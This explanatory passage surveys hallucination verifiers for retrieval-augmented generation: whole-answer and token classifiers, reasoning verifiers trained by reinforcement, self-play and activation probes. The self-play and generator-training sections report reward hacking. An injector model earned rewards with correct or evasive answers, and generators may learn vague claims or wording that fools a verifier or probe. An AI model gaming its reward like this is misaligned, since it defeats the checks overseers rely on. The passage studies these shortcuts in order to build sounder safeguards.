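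### HHEM, which scores the whole answer

Vectara, which sells retrieval-augmented generation, has a classifier called HHEM that scores the full answer at once instead of splitting it. HHEM takes the source and the answer and returns a number from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). An answer that scores 0.5 or less counts as hallucinated. According to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, the free version has only about 110 million parameters.

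In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the source describes the plot of the film *Boyhood* without naming its director or writers, but the summary adds their names. The first open version of HHEM scored the summary 0.98, almost perfectly grounded, while version 2.1 scored it 0.26. Readers can't tell from a single score that the added names are the problem and the plot description is fine.

The free version misses many errors in longer texts. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares it with the paid HHEM-2.3 on the news summaries in *RAGTruth*, grouped by the length of the source. In every group, the free version caught at most 37.7% of the hallucinated summaries, while the paid one caught at least 75.8%. Vectara has an obvious interest in this comparison, but it is unlikely to have understated its own free model's performance. On summaries of city council meetings, both versions did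 better with longer sources, so length alone doesn't explain the missed errors.

### Labelling every word

A token classifier removes the need to decide what counts as a claim. The best-known open example is *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025), which is built on ModernBERT. ModernBERT is an encoder, a network that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that reflects the text on both sides of it. It can read 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for the original BERT. LettuceDetect uses up to 4,096, which is enough for the longest example in *RAGTruth*, at 2,632 tokens.

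The verifier takes the source, the question and the answer as a single sequence, separated by markers. The encoder processes all three together, so its representation of "1937" in the bridge answer can reflect the "1931" in the source. A small final layer then converts each answer token's representation into a probability that the token is hallucinated.

For training, Kovács and Recski turned the human-marked spans in *RAGTruth* into labels, 1 for every token inside a marked span and 0 for every other answer token. They ignored the four types of error that the annotators had distinguished. The training loss is cross-entropy, averaged over the n answer tokens:

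L = −(1/n) Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Here yₜ is the label of token t and pₜ is the predicted probability that it is hallucinated. If "1937" is one token with label 1, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Tokens in the source and question add nothing, because they have no labels. Training runs through the data six times.

After training, LettuceDetect joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into one span. If the bridge answer's tokens "in" and "1937" score 0.2 and 0.9, it marks only the year. This rule can also produce fragments. If the encoder splits the year into "19" and "37", LettuceDetect may mark only "37", since the source also has a year beginning with 19. One low-scoring word in the middle of an invented phrase splits it into two spans. Both partial and split spans lower the span score.

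The method can be used with other languages and encoders. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic, using a newer multilingual encoder and faulty answers that a language model wrote for training.

Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) had already built Luna, a token classifier for sources too long to process at once. Luna splits the source into windows and processes each one with the full question and answer. It keeps each answer token's highest support score across the windows, then uses the lowest of these as the score for the whole answer. This is the earlier formula, with tokens in place of claims.

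In an example from the Luna paper, an answer says that Washington, D.C., the capital of the US, was founded in 1791. One window of the source mentions the capital and another gives the founding date. No window supports the whole answer, so a classifier that gave one verdict per window would raise a false alarm, but Luna finds support for each part. However, Luna may also accept a statement whose two halves are supported in different windows, even though the source never connects them.

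Luna's performance was 32% lower on legal contracts of more than 16,000 tokens than on those under 5,000. The drop was 44% for a version that gave one verdict per window. Scoring by token therefore reduces the drop on long sources but doesn't eliminate it.

Kovács and Recski report an F1 of 79.2 on *RAGTruth* for the larger LettuceDetect model, against 65.4 for Luna. The difference is weak evidence about which design is better, because LettuceDetect was trained on other examples from *RAGTruth* and Luna was not. Luna was trained only on question-answering data labelled by GPT-4-turbo, while two thirds of the *RAGTruth* test consists of summaries and business descriptions.

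### Accuracy and speed on the same 2,700 answers

In October 2026 Rathmayr and colleagues ran both kinds of classifier on the standard *RAGTruth* test set of 2,700 responses:

| Verifier | Parameters | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Average time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 396 million | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| LettuceDetect-base | 150 million | 0.840 | 0.751 | 53 ms |
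| MiniCheck | 770 million | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms, on a much older processor |

MiniCheck's result looks poor for a model that matched GPT-4 in its own tests. Within each of the three tasks it was worse still, with an AUROC between 0.490 and 0.605. But the comparison favours LettuceDetect, which learned from the same annotators' labels on the same three tasks. Two of the three researchers who made the comparison also developed LettuceDetect. The researchers also report a single MiniCheck judgement for each response, although the model was built to check one sentence at a time. When Ramamurthy and colleagues tested the smaller MiniCheck model on claims from *RAGTruth*, it reached 78.8% balanced accuracy. AUROC and balanced accuracy are different measures, but MiniCheck, which was close to guessing on whole responses, clearly does much better on the kind of input it was trained for.

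LettuceDetect's times are short enough for it to check each answer before a user sees it. Kovács and Recski reported a higher speed of 30 to 60 examples per second, or 17 to 33 ms each, possibly because they processed several examples at once. The slower times are more relevant to a user waiting for one answer.

Rathmayr and colleagues argue that these classifiers rely on surface wording and may pass an invented statement that reads like a fluent paraphrase of the source. A wrong year is easy to catch because it contradicts a particular word in the source. An answer might instead say, "By 1974 the Tarn Bridge was showing its age." The year is correct, and wear is a plausible reason to close a bridge for repairs, but the source gives no reason for the closure, which could have followed a flood or a collision. No single word contradicts the source, so a token classifier may pass them all.

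The scores for each task fit this explanation. LettuceDetect-large had an AUROC of 0.897 on business descriptions, where many facts can be matched to a field in a database record, but only 0.746 on news summaries, which compress and reword long articles. In its developers' own test, it found 35% of the faulty text in summaries. None of these tests measures paraphrased additions separately, so the link to paraphrase is an inference.

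The weakness is probably due to the models' small size rather than to reading only text. *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation* (Yamada and Arase, 2025) describes a 125-million-parameter classifier that gives one verdict per response. On a subset of the *RAGTruth* test, it slightly outscored GPT-4o prompted as a judge, with an F1 of 69.5 against 68.8. It took 0.03 seconds per response, while GPT-4o took 2.01. On summaries alone, however, it scored 41.4 and GPT-4o scored 63.6. GPT-4o also read only the text, but it is a far larger model and apparently better at comparing a long article with a short summary.

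### HaluGate, a pipeline for live use

In December 2025 vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* introduced HaluGate, which combines a token classifier with an entailment classifier. vLLM is an open-source project for running language models on servers. HaluGate belongs to its router, a program that passes requests and answers between an application and the models. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether it asks for facts. Requests for poems, code or opinions skip all further checks.
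2. For a factual request, the router looks for results from tools, such as a database lookup, to use as the source. If there are none, it lets the answer through with a label saying that nobody has verified it.
3. If there is a source, a token classifier modelled on LettuceDetect marks the answer tokens that score above 0.8.
4. An entailment classifier compares each marked span with the source. If the source supports the span, HaluGate drops the flag. If the source contradicts it, the flag gets a severity of 4, and if the source does neither, a severity of 2.

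In vLLM's example, a database gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model's output gives 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate flags both figures as contradictions.

In the example settings, HaluGate puts its warning in the HTTP headers sent with the answer, which only the application reads, so the user may not see it. The application can then show a notice or send the answer to a human reviewer. Operators can also have HaluGate insert the warning into the answer, block the answer, or only log the problem.

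The prompt check takes about 12 ms, which is the only significant delay for requests that skip the later steps. Without a graphics processor, a full check typically adds 76 ms, or 162 ms in slow cases. These totals must be for fairly short sources, because vLLM also reports that the token classifier alone takes about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens of source and 365 ms for 16,000. Even 365 ms is short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM assumes for writing an answer. vLLM also claims that skipping non-factual prompts improves efficiency by 72.2%, but it says these are about 35% of requests, so skipping them would normally save about 35% of the work.

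The first step classified 96.4% of the prompts in vLLM's validation data correctly. When it mistakes a factual question for a creative one, the answer is returned without a check or a warning.

The token classifier makes far more mistakes. vLLM reports that it has an F1 of 59%, misses nearly half of all hallucinations, and is wrong in a third of its flags. vLLM also tried training a single classifier to find errors and name their type, but its F1 was only 21.7%, so a separate entailment classifier identifies the type of error. That classifier can remove false flags, but it examines only the spans that the token classifier has marked, so it can't recover errors the token classifier missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the four steps together.

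## Verifiers that reason, and training them by reinforcement

Suppose someone asks how many years the Tarn Bridge stayed open before it closed for repairs, and the generator answers "53". The source gives only the years 1931 and 1974, so no figure in it directly contradicts the answer. A verifier has to subtract to get 43, then compare that with the answer. The classifiers in the previous section return their scores without writing down intermediate steps like these. A generative verifier is a language model, usually with 4 to 8 billion parameters, that can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

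Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, measured how much the written reasoning helps. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can answer with or without reasoning first, and gave it no training for the task. These are some of its macro-F1 scores:

| Test set | Content | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | Questions about company accounts | 56.7 | 83.0 |
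| DROP | Reading questions that often need counting or arithmetic | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| RAGTruth | Question answering only | 58.3 | 61.3 |
| HaluEval | Question answering from Wikipedia | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Average of all seven sets | | 64.9 | 76.7 |

Reasoning helped most where the check takes several steps. It also helped with summaries, where small classifiers are weak, but made little difference to ordinary question answering. The model took about 1.8 times as long with reasoning as without it.

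### Copying a larger model's reasons

The early generative verifiers learned by imitation. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) took 600 examples from each of four question-answering sets and used GPT-4o to make half of the answers subtly wrong. GPT-4o then wrote a justification for every label. For altered answers, the prompt described the change and included an instruction not to mention that description. GPT-4o therefore had the verdict when it wrote the justifications and didn't have to find the errors.

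The team fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on these 2,400 examples, training each to reproduce the justification and then the word PASS or FAIL. On HaluBench, a set of 15,000 test examples released with the verifier, the 70-billion-parameter Lynx averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o and 80.1% for the untuned Llama.

The largest gains came on DROP (from 69.4% to 86.4%) and CovidQA (from 85.0% to 97.5%). Both datasets also supplied training examples, and GPT-4o had planted errors in the training and test answers in the same way. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) leaves out Lynx's results on four datasets because they overlap with Lynx's training data.

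On the *RAGTruth* answers, which contain natural errors, Lynx scored 80.2%, below the untuned model's 83.8%. Only 160 of those 900 answers are faulty, so a verifier that passed every answer would have scored 82.2%. Training with 2,000 more *RAGTruth* examples raised Lynx's score to 85.8%.

Lynx also raised many false alarms in later use. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The system's developers ran Lynx on 2,989 answers. Lynx caught almost every hallucination, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, depending on the version of the system. It often failed an answer for being incomplete or for declining to answer. The developers had GPT-5 reread every flagged answer to remove these cases. Patronus AI's *Detecting hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation* states that the company has since retired Lynx as a product.

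RAG-HAT, also from 2024, was trained on the *RAGTruth* annotations and explanations written by GPT-4-turbo. It reached an F1 of 83.9 on whole *RAGTruth* responses, above the 79.2 of the larger LettuceDetect model. The explanations may not be the reason for that result, though. *Hallucination Self-Play* compares RAG-HAT with a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained only on the human-marked spans and wrote no reasoning. Averaged over the three tasks, that model scored 78.9 and RAG-HAT scored 78.0.

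### Learning from the verdict

Imitation needs a written justification for every example, and it trains the model to match one particular wording even if another would lead to the same verdict. Reinforcement learning needs only the label. Most recent verifiers use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works like this:

1. The verifier reads a document and a claim and makes several separate attempts, often eight. The sampling is random, so the attempts differ in their reasoning and sometimes in their verdicts.
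2. A program gives each attempt a reward. In the simplest case, this is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average to get the attempt's "advantage".
4. The training step makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage slightly more probable and the text of those with a negative advantage slightly less probable. A cap limits how much one update can change, and many versions also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point.

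For attempt i with reward Rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two of eight attempts correctly reject the claim that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1937. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If six attempts had been correct, each would have got an advantage of only about 0.6, so a correct attempt changes the model more when correct attempts are rare.

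If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. Dong and colleagues found this to be a serious obstacle when training verifiers to mark spans. Larger groups make it more likely that some attempt at a hard example succeeds, but they waste computation on examples the model always gets right. Dong and colleagues also note that GRPO tends to make the reasoning longer without making it more accurate.

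SOPO adds a larger teacher model to the verifier's training. When an attempt scores poorly, the teacher often comments on the faulty reasoning and asks a guiding question without giving the answer, and the verifier tries again. This gives the verifier an incentive to do badly at first and collect the reward after a hint. To counter this, SOPO averages the reward over all tries and lowers it further for each extra try.

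They compared three ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter model on *RAGTruth*:

| Training | F1 for whole responses | F1 for spans |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.7 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 84.0 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then SOPO | 84.8 | 63.3 |

Reinforcement learning with GRPO made the verifier better at marking spans, the task the reward measured, but barely changed how well it judged whole responses. It also made the verifier flag less often. For whole responses, precision rose from 83.4 to 87.9, while recall fell from 86.0 to 80.5.

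The reward probably explains this. The verifier gets the full reward of 1 for marking nothing in a sound answer, but for a faulty answer it gets only the F1 of its marked text, which is below 1 unless the boundaries are exact. Marking nothing is therefore often the safer choice. RL4HS, the earlier system for span marking, introduced a correction for this imbalance. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the correction restored some of the lost recall but left span F1 almost unchanged, at 60.4.

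### FaithLens and the test of an explanation

Rewarding a verifier only for its verdict gives a lucky guess full reward and does nothing to make the verifier's reasoning useful to a person deciding whether to trust the flag. Si and colleagues designed FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter verifier, to produce a short explanation as well as a verdict, and they reward both.

They started from the public data that Lei and colleagues had used for FactCG, which has labels but no explanations. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a much larger reasoning model, read each document and claim and wrote a chain of reasoning, an explanation for the user and a verdict. Three filters then removed weak examples:

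- The label filter drops an example if DeepSeek's verdict differs from the label in the dataset. This removes bad reasoning and probably many wrong labels, but also hard examples that DeepSeek got wrong.
- The explanation filter uses Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Si and colleagues were about to train. It measures how probable the model finds the correct label after reading the document, the claim and the chain of reasoning, and then measures this again with the explanation added. The example stays only if the explanation makes the correct label more probable.
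- The diversity filter groups similar pairs of document and claim and picks the most central pair from each group as a test case. It then shows Llama the candidate example before each test case, as a demonstration. The candidate stays if it makes the correct label more probable in at least half of the test cases.

The label filter alone would leave too many easy examples, and the diversity filter partly corrects this. Filtering reduced the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.

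After fine-tuning on the filtered examples, Si and colleagues applied GRPO with a reward made up of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

R = R_verdict + R_explanation + R_format

The reward for FaithLens has three parts. The first checks its verdict against the label. For the second, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B without FaithLens's training reads the document, the claim and FaithLens's explanation, then gives its own verdict, and FaithLens gets the point if that verdict is correct. The third checks that the output has the required layout.

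If the claim is that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1937, the explanation "The document says the bridge opened in May 1931" should lead the untrained model to reject it. A vaguer explanation, such as "The document discusses the history of a bridge", may not. But "This claim is false" might also work, because the untrained model could accept it without evidence. The reward measures whether an explanation leads the untrained model to the right label, so it only indirectly indicates whether the explanation cites the right evidence.

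Si and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn to see how much each contributed. They averaged macro-F1 over twelve test sets, and GPT-4.1 scored the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness:

| Version | Macro-F1 | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 56.3 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuned directly on all 52,000 examples | 79.1 | none |
| FaithLens without the filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
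| FaithLens without reinforcement | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| FaithLens without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Complete FaithLens | 86.4 | 90.4 |

Direct fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the gain in accuracy. Filtering and reinforcement each add several points. The explanation reward raises accuracy by only 0.7 points but the explanation score by 5.7.

Human raters also compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's. They judged FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but found GPT-4o's slightly more readable. The GPT-4.1 scores cover only cases in which FaithLens's verdict was correct, so they don't measure the quality of its explanations when it is wrong, which is when a fluent explanation could do the most harm.

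### Reports that locate and correct the error

Liu and colleagues went further with HDM-4B-RL, which returns a report containing a verdict, an explanation, a list of the faulty passages and a corrected answer. They worried that fine-tuning would damage Qwen3-4B's ability to reason, so they used GRPO alone. The training data consisted of 18,453 examples that other models had produced from Wikipedia articles. The reward is

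R = R_structure + 0.5 × R_verdict + 0.5 × R_location

The reward gives a correct layout twice the weight of a correct verdict. This matters less than it seems to, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the layout part cancels out once every attempt has the right layout. The location part adds up how well the listed passages match the faulty sentences, then divides by the number of faulty sentences. It does not penalize listing sound sentences, so a verifier that lists every sentence of a faulty answer still gets full credit for location.

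Reinforcement learning raised the average macro-F1 from 76.7 to 79.7, compared with 77.3 for the 8-billion-parameter Lynx and 82.6 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Turning on reasoning before this training had produced a gain of almost 12 points, about four times the gain from reinforcement learning. On DROP, the training lowered the score slightly, from 76.2 to 74.4.

A generative verifier can also misquote the text it is checking. In a test on 285 faulty summaries, fewer than half of the passages that HDM-4B-RL listed appeared word for word in the summary. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were no better when they had to produce the whole report at once. Software can't highlight a passage that doesn't appear in the summary. A token classifier avoids this problem because it labels the words in place.

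A written PASS or FAIL also doesn't rank answers by how suspect they are. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector trained by reinforcement to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the answers it scores at 70% should be faulty. On examples from *RAGTruth*, its AUROC was 0.788 with a general question and 0.880 with one specifically about faithfulness. The wording mattered much less on two other fact-checking datasets, where the best general question came within 0.03 of the best specific one.

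According to *HalluGuard* (2025), IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 can answer yes or no with or without its reasoning, so an operator can choose between speed and explanation. A verifier called HaluCheck (not the dataset of the same name) is trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse outputs. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) fine-tunes a model of only 2 billion parameters and then trains it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for stock phrases and repetition. The model's diagnosis then guides a second attempt at the answer.

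### Training against errors that get harder

Under GRPO, a verifier learns nothing more from a planted error once it catches that error in every attempt. As the verifier improves, it therefore learns from less and less of a fixed training set. *Hallucination Self-Play* (July 2026) addresses this by training two copies of the same small model against each other. An injector, which the paper calls the generator, writes wrong answers, and a detector trains on them.

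The reasoning version of the detector starts without explanations from any larger model. The base model writes several chains of reasoning for each human-labelled example, and a program keeps those whose marked spans cover all of the true errors. After fine-tuning on these, each round of self-play has five steps:

1. The injector receives a question from HotpotQA, a set of quiz questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. It reads the passages and writes a plausible wrong answer.
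2. The detector, which does not change during this stage, judges the answer ten times with random sampling.
3. The injector gets a reward that depends on how often the detector caught the error, and GRPO updates the injector.
4. The researchers freeze the injector and have it write new wrong answers. They keep the ones that earn a positive reward.
5. The base model writes faithful answers to the same kind of question, and GRPO trains the detector to tell the two kinds apart.

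If a is the share of the ten judgements that caught the error, the injector's basic reward is

r = 1 − a if a > 0, and r = 0 if a = 0

An error that the detector catches three times in ten earns a reward of 0.7. The highest reward is 0.9, for an error caught once in ten, and an error caught every time earns 0. An error that the detector never catches also earns 0, since it may be too hard to learn from.

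The formula favours errors that are too hard for the detector to learn from efficiently. The detector makes eight attempts at each example during training. If it catches an error one time in ten, all eight attempts will miss it 43% of the time, and the example then has no effect. If it catches an error half the time, all eight attempts will agree less than 1% of the time. A reward that peaked nearer a 50% catch rate might therefore produce more useful examples.

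With only this reward, the injector learned to give correct answers. The detector correctly judged most of them faithful but sometimes raised a false alarm. The formula treats that pattern as a very well-hidden error and gives a high reward. These correct answers were then added to the detector's training data, labeled "hallucinated".

The researchers responded by adding two checks, and an answer earns a reward only if it passes at least one. The first checks that the known correct answer is missing, using a text search and a model that looks for other forms of the same name. The second checks for a name or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

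The injector then began to refuse or to give evasive answers, which pass the first gate because they don't contain the correct answer. In the paper's example, a question asks in what year a certain English chemist died. The evasive answer identifies him as William Crookes and says that he was active in the mid-19th century, but gives no year. The researchers added a penalty for such answers, using a list of typical refusal phrases and a model that checks whether the answer addresses the question. The full reward is

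r_injector = −1 if the answer is evasive or trivial, and otherwise g × r

where g is 1 if the answer passes at least one gate and 0 if it passes neither.

Suppose the question is when the Tarn Bridge opened. The answer "1931" passes neither gate and earns 0. The answer "1937" passes the first gate and earns 0.7 if the detector catches it three times in ten. The answer "It opened to great local interest" earns −1.

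The researchers tested these safeguards on 500 new questions and checked ten answers from each version by hand. Without the gates, all 500 answers earned a reward, but none of the ten was a hallucination. With the gates but no penalty for evasion, 277 earned a reward and seven of the ten were real hallucinations. With both the gates and the penalty, 91 earned a reward and nine of the ten were real hallucinations. Ten answers are too few for a precise rate, since nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 56%. The paper also gives an average reward of 1.0 for the version without gates, although the formula allows at most 0.9, so the reported rewards may be unreliable. Even so, the difference between none and nine is large enough to show that the gates worked.

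### What self-play gained

On *RAGTruth*, the average F1 of the 7-billion-parameter detector that reasons rose from 67.4 to 72.9 after one round, 73.8 after two and 74.3 after three. Training the same starting model by reinforcement on the human labels gave 70.1, and GPT-4o with reasoning scored 74.5. After the first round, most of the improvement came from business descriptions, which rose from 78.3 to 81.4. The score for summaries did not improve. All of the self-play used quiz questions, so the gain on business descriptions shows some transfer to a different task.

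However, the version that doesn't reason was more accurate. It scored 78.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on *RAGTruth* and 80.5 after one round of self-play, about six points above the best reasoning version. The gap is widest on business descriptions (91.5 against 81.4). This is probably because the non-reasoning version learned directly from the annotators' labels, including conventions that a model can't work out by reasoning about the document, such as counting it as an error to read an empty field as "no". Writing out its reasons therefore doesn't necessarily make a verifier better, at least when plenty of labels from the same annotators are available.

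*Hallucination Self-Play* also tests a 4-billion-parameter detector on Seo and colleagues' cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets that MiniCheck's developers assembled. The detector's average macro-F1 rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and to 84.4 after two.

For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with an injector that never changed. The score still rose to 83.3 after the first round, but it fell to 73.6 after the second, well below where it had started. The worst losses were on summaries, from 76.7 to 58.1 on one set of news summaries and from 84.4 to 62.6 on a set of meeting summaries. Perhaps the detector had learned to rely on patterns specific to that injector. More reinforcement on the same kind of planted error can make a verifier much worse at detecting natural errors, so developers need a separate test set to know when to stop.

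### How the verifiers compare on LLM-AggreFact

Published averages for this collection don't always cover the same sets. The 86.4 for FaithLens and 86.1 for GPT-5.2 include a twelfth set, HoVer, which tests multi-step claims. The self-play paper prints these figures beside its own average of 84.4, which covers only the eleven sets in LLM-AggreFact. Recalculated for those eleven, the averages are:

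| Verifier | Parameters | Writes reasoning first | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 8 billion | yes | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | not public | yes | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, prompted | much larger | yes | 84.8 |
| Self-play detector, round 2 | 4 billion | yes | 84.4 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | no | 81.2 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | yes | 80.1 |
| FactCG | 435 million | no | 78.6 |
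| AlignScore | 355 million | no | 75.8 |

Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck, a small verifier that writes out its reasoning. It scores lower than MiniCheck, which doesn't write out any reasoning, so reasoning alone doesn't explain their ranking. The two models also differ in training data, size and base model.

FaithLens also scores higher than DeepSeek, which generated the explanations FaithLens was trained on. This is possible because the filters removed DeepSeek's wrong verdicts and the reinforcement training used labels from other sources.

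FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, is less convincing. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the twelve sets, FaithLens scored higher on four, and they tied on one. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because GPT-5.2 did badly on one set of news summaries and one of meeting summaries. Each set also has only about a hundred examples, so chance can move a single score by several points.

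### Training the generator on a verifier's verdicts

Developers can also use a verifier to train the generator it checks. The generator writes answers, the verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ideally the generator then makes fewer errors, but the reward depends only on the errors the verifier flags.

The easiest way for a generator to avoid being flagged is to make vaguer or fewer claims. If someone asks when the Tarn Bridge opened, the answer "in the twentieth century" is fully supported by the source but too vague to be useful. A verifier that checks only for support will pass it, and will also pass an answer that leaves out the difficult part of the question. A generator could also learn to phrase false statements in ways the verifier tends to accept.

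Such shortcuts appeared quickly in the self-play experiments. The injector was supposed to write errors, but it too was trained on a verifier's verdicts. It earned rewards first for correct answers and then for evasive ones, and wrote errors as intended only after the researchers added checks that did not depend on the detector. This suggests that a model trained on verdicts alone mainly gets better at obtaining the rewarded verdict. Whether its answers also become more accurate depends on how well other checks prevent the shortcuts.

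*Features as Rewards* (2026) trains an ordinary generator, Gemma 3 12B. The system picks out names and other details that may be hallucinated, has the generator try different ways of dealing with them, and rewards these attempts with the help of a probe on a model's internal activations. As a safeguard, the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Otherwise, training could change the generator's activations until the probe no longer detected errors that were still in the text.

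The frozen copy prevents that, but the generator may still learn wording that the probe misjudges, so a fall in the number of flags would not show that the answers had improved. To find out, human annotators or a verifier not used in the training would have to check the new answers and count how many questions the generator still answers in full.

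## Verifiers that read another model's internal states

A verifier turns the source and the answer into numbers at each layer before it writes a verdict. Those numbers may contain information that is missing from the verdict, and probing can read that information directly.

A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called its hidden state or activations. In Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, the list has 2,048 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

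P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Researchers train a probe without changing the language model. They run labelled answers through the model, save the hidden states, and look for the weights that best separate good answers from bad ones.

### Why a probe on the generator doesn't last

Most probes take their activations from the generator. SAPLMA, a classifier from 2023, assumes that a model's hidden states show whether its own statement is true. ReDeEP measures how much an answer draws on the source and how much on what the generator memorised in training. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues tested both in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025).

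Such a probe works only with the generator it was trained on. Another model may have 5,120 entries per token, and then the old weights don't fit. Even if the number of entries matches, the 300th entry represents something different, because nothing in training makes two models arrange their information in the same way. A company that switches generators therefore has to extract new activations and fit a new probe. Outsiders can't do this for a closed commercial model, because the provider returns only text.

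Probing the activations of an observer, a separate open model that reads the finished answer, avoids both problems. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) described an observer probe before Rathmayr and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work of this kind. The observer, Google's open model Gemma-2, read a news article and a summary, and the probe used its hidden state at the final full stop. The probe's F1 was 0.99 on one set of news summaries and 0.97 on another. On short stories that end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, it was 0.75, or 0.84 with a larger observer.

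Language models wrote all of these errors on request, so O'Neill and colleagues warn that the scores may be too high. Their probe may also partly measure repetition. On a million passages of unrelated text, it gave its lowest hallucination scores to repetitive ones. When they pushed a generator's activations strongly in the "faithful" direction, 84% of its output was repetitive and its hallucination rate was still 35%. A summary that repeats its source is usually faithful to it, so a probe could score well partly by detecting copied text.

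### The Grounding Probe, step by step

Rathmayr and colleagues trained their version, the Grounding Probe, on the 15,090 human-labelled training responses in *RAGTruth*. It works like this:

1. The observer reads the source passages, the question and the answer as one text of up to 4,096 tokens. It writes nothing, and its weights never change.
2. A program takes the hidden states from one middle layer and averages them over the tokens of the answer.
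3. The program rescales each entry of the average by subtracting that entry's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training data varies most, reduces the list to 512 numbers.
5. Logistic regression turns the 512 numbers into the probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

For an answer of n tokens with hidden states hₜ, the calculation is

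h = (1/n) Σₜ hₜ

z = (h − μ) / s

x = Wᵀz

P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where μ and s are the training means and standard deviations, and W holds the 512 directions. After training, all of this collapses into a single weighted sum that takes less than half a millisecond. Almost all the running time goes to the observer's reading of the text.

The program leaves out the source and question tokens because their hidden states can't show whether the answer is correct. These models process tokens from left to right, so a source token's hidden state is the same whatever answer follows. The program averages over the answer tokens because an error can be anywhere in the answer. In the Tarn Bridge example, the wrong year is in the first sentence, so a probe that uses only the last token can detect it only if that token's hidden state still contains some information about the error.

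Rathmayr and colleagues tested where to read by cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, which gives lower scores than the full training set. These are the AUROCs:

| Where the probe reads | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer, best middle layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Average over the answer, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
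| Second-last token of the answer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

The last row is close to chance, as expected, because the observer hasn't read the answer at that point. The middle layers may work better than the final one because the final layer mostly serves to predict the next word, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The experiment covered only the upper half of each model, and the best layer for Llama was the lowest one tested, so a lower layer might work better.

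Step 3 includes rescaling because training penalises all large weights equally. Without it, an entry with naturally large values would need only a small weight to influence the result, so it would incur little penalty.

The reduction to 512 numbers keeps the probe from memorising its training data. With all 5,120 entries from the 14-billion-parameter observer, the probe ranked its training answers almost perfectly (0.9995) but reached only 0.801 on the test set. With 512 numbers, it reached 0.894. Across the four observers, the reduction added between 0.028 and 0.102 to the test score.

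The probe needs a limit on how much it can memorise, but a stronger penalty on large weights provides one just as well. With the penalty tuned on the training data, probes that used every entry scored between 0.886 and 0.900, slightly better than the reduced probes. Rathmayr and colleagues kept the 512 numbers because that version needs no tuning and the difference was smaller than a margin they had set in advance.

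The probe was linear so that it could only pick up what the observer had already computed. A more complex classifier might learn to do part of the checking itself. None was tested, so it's unknown whether one would have been more accurate.

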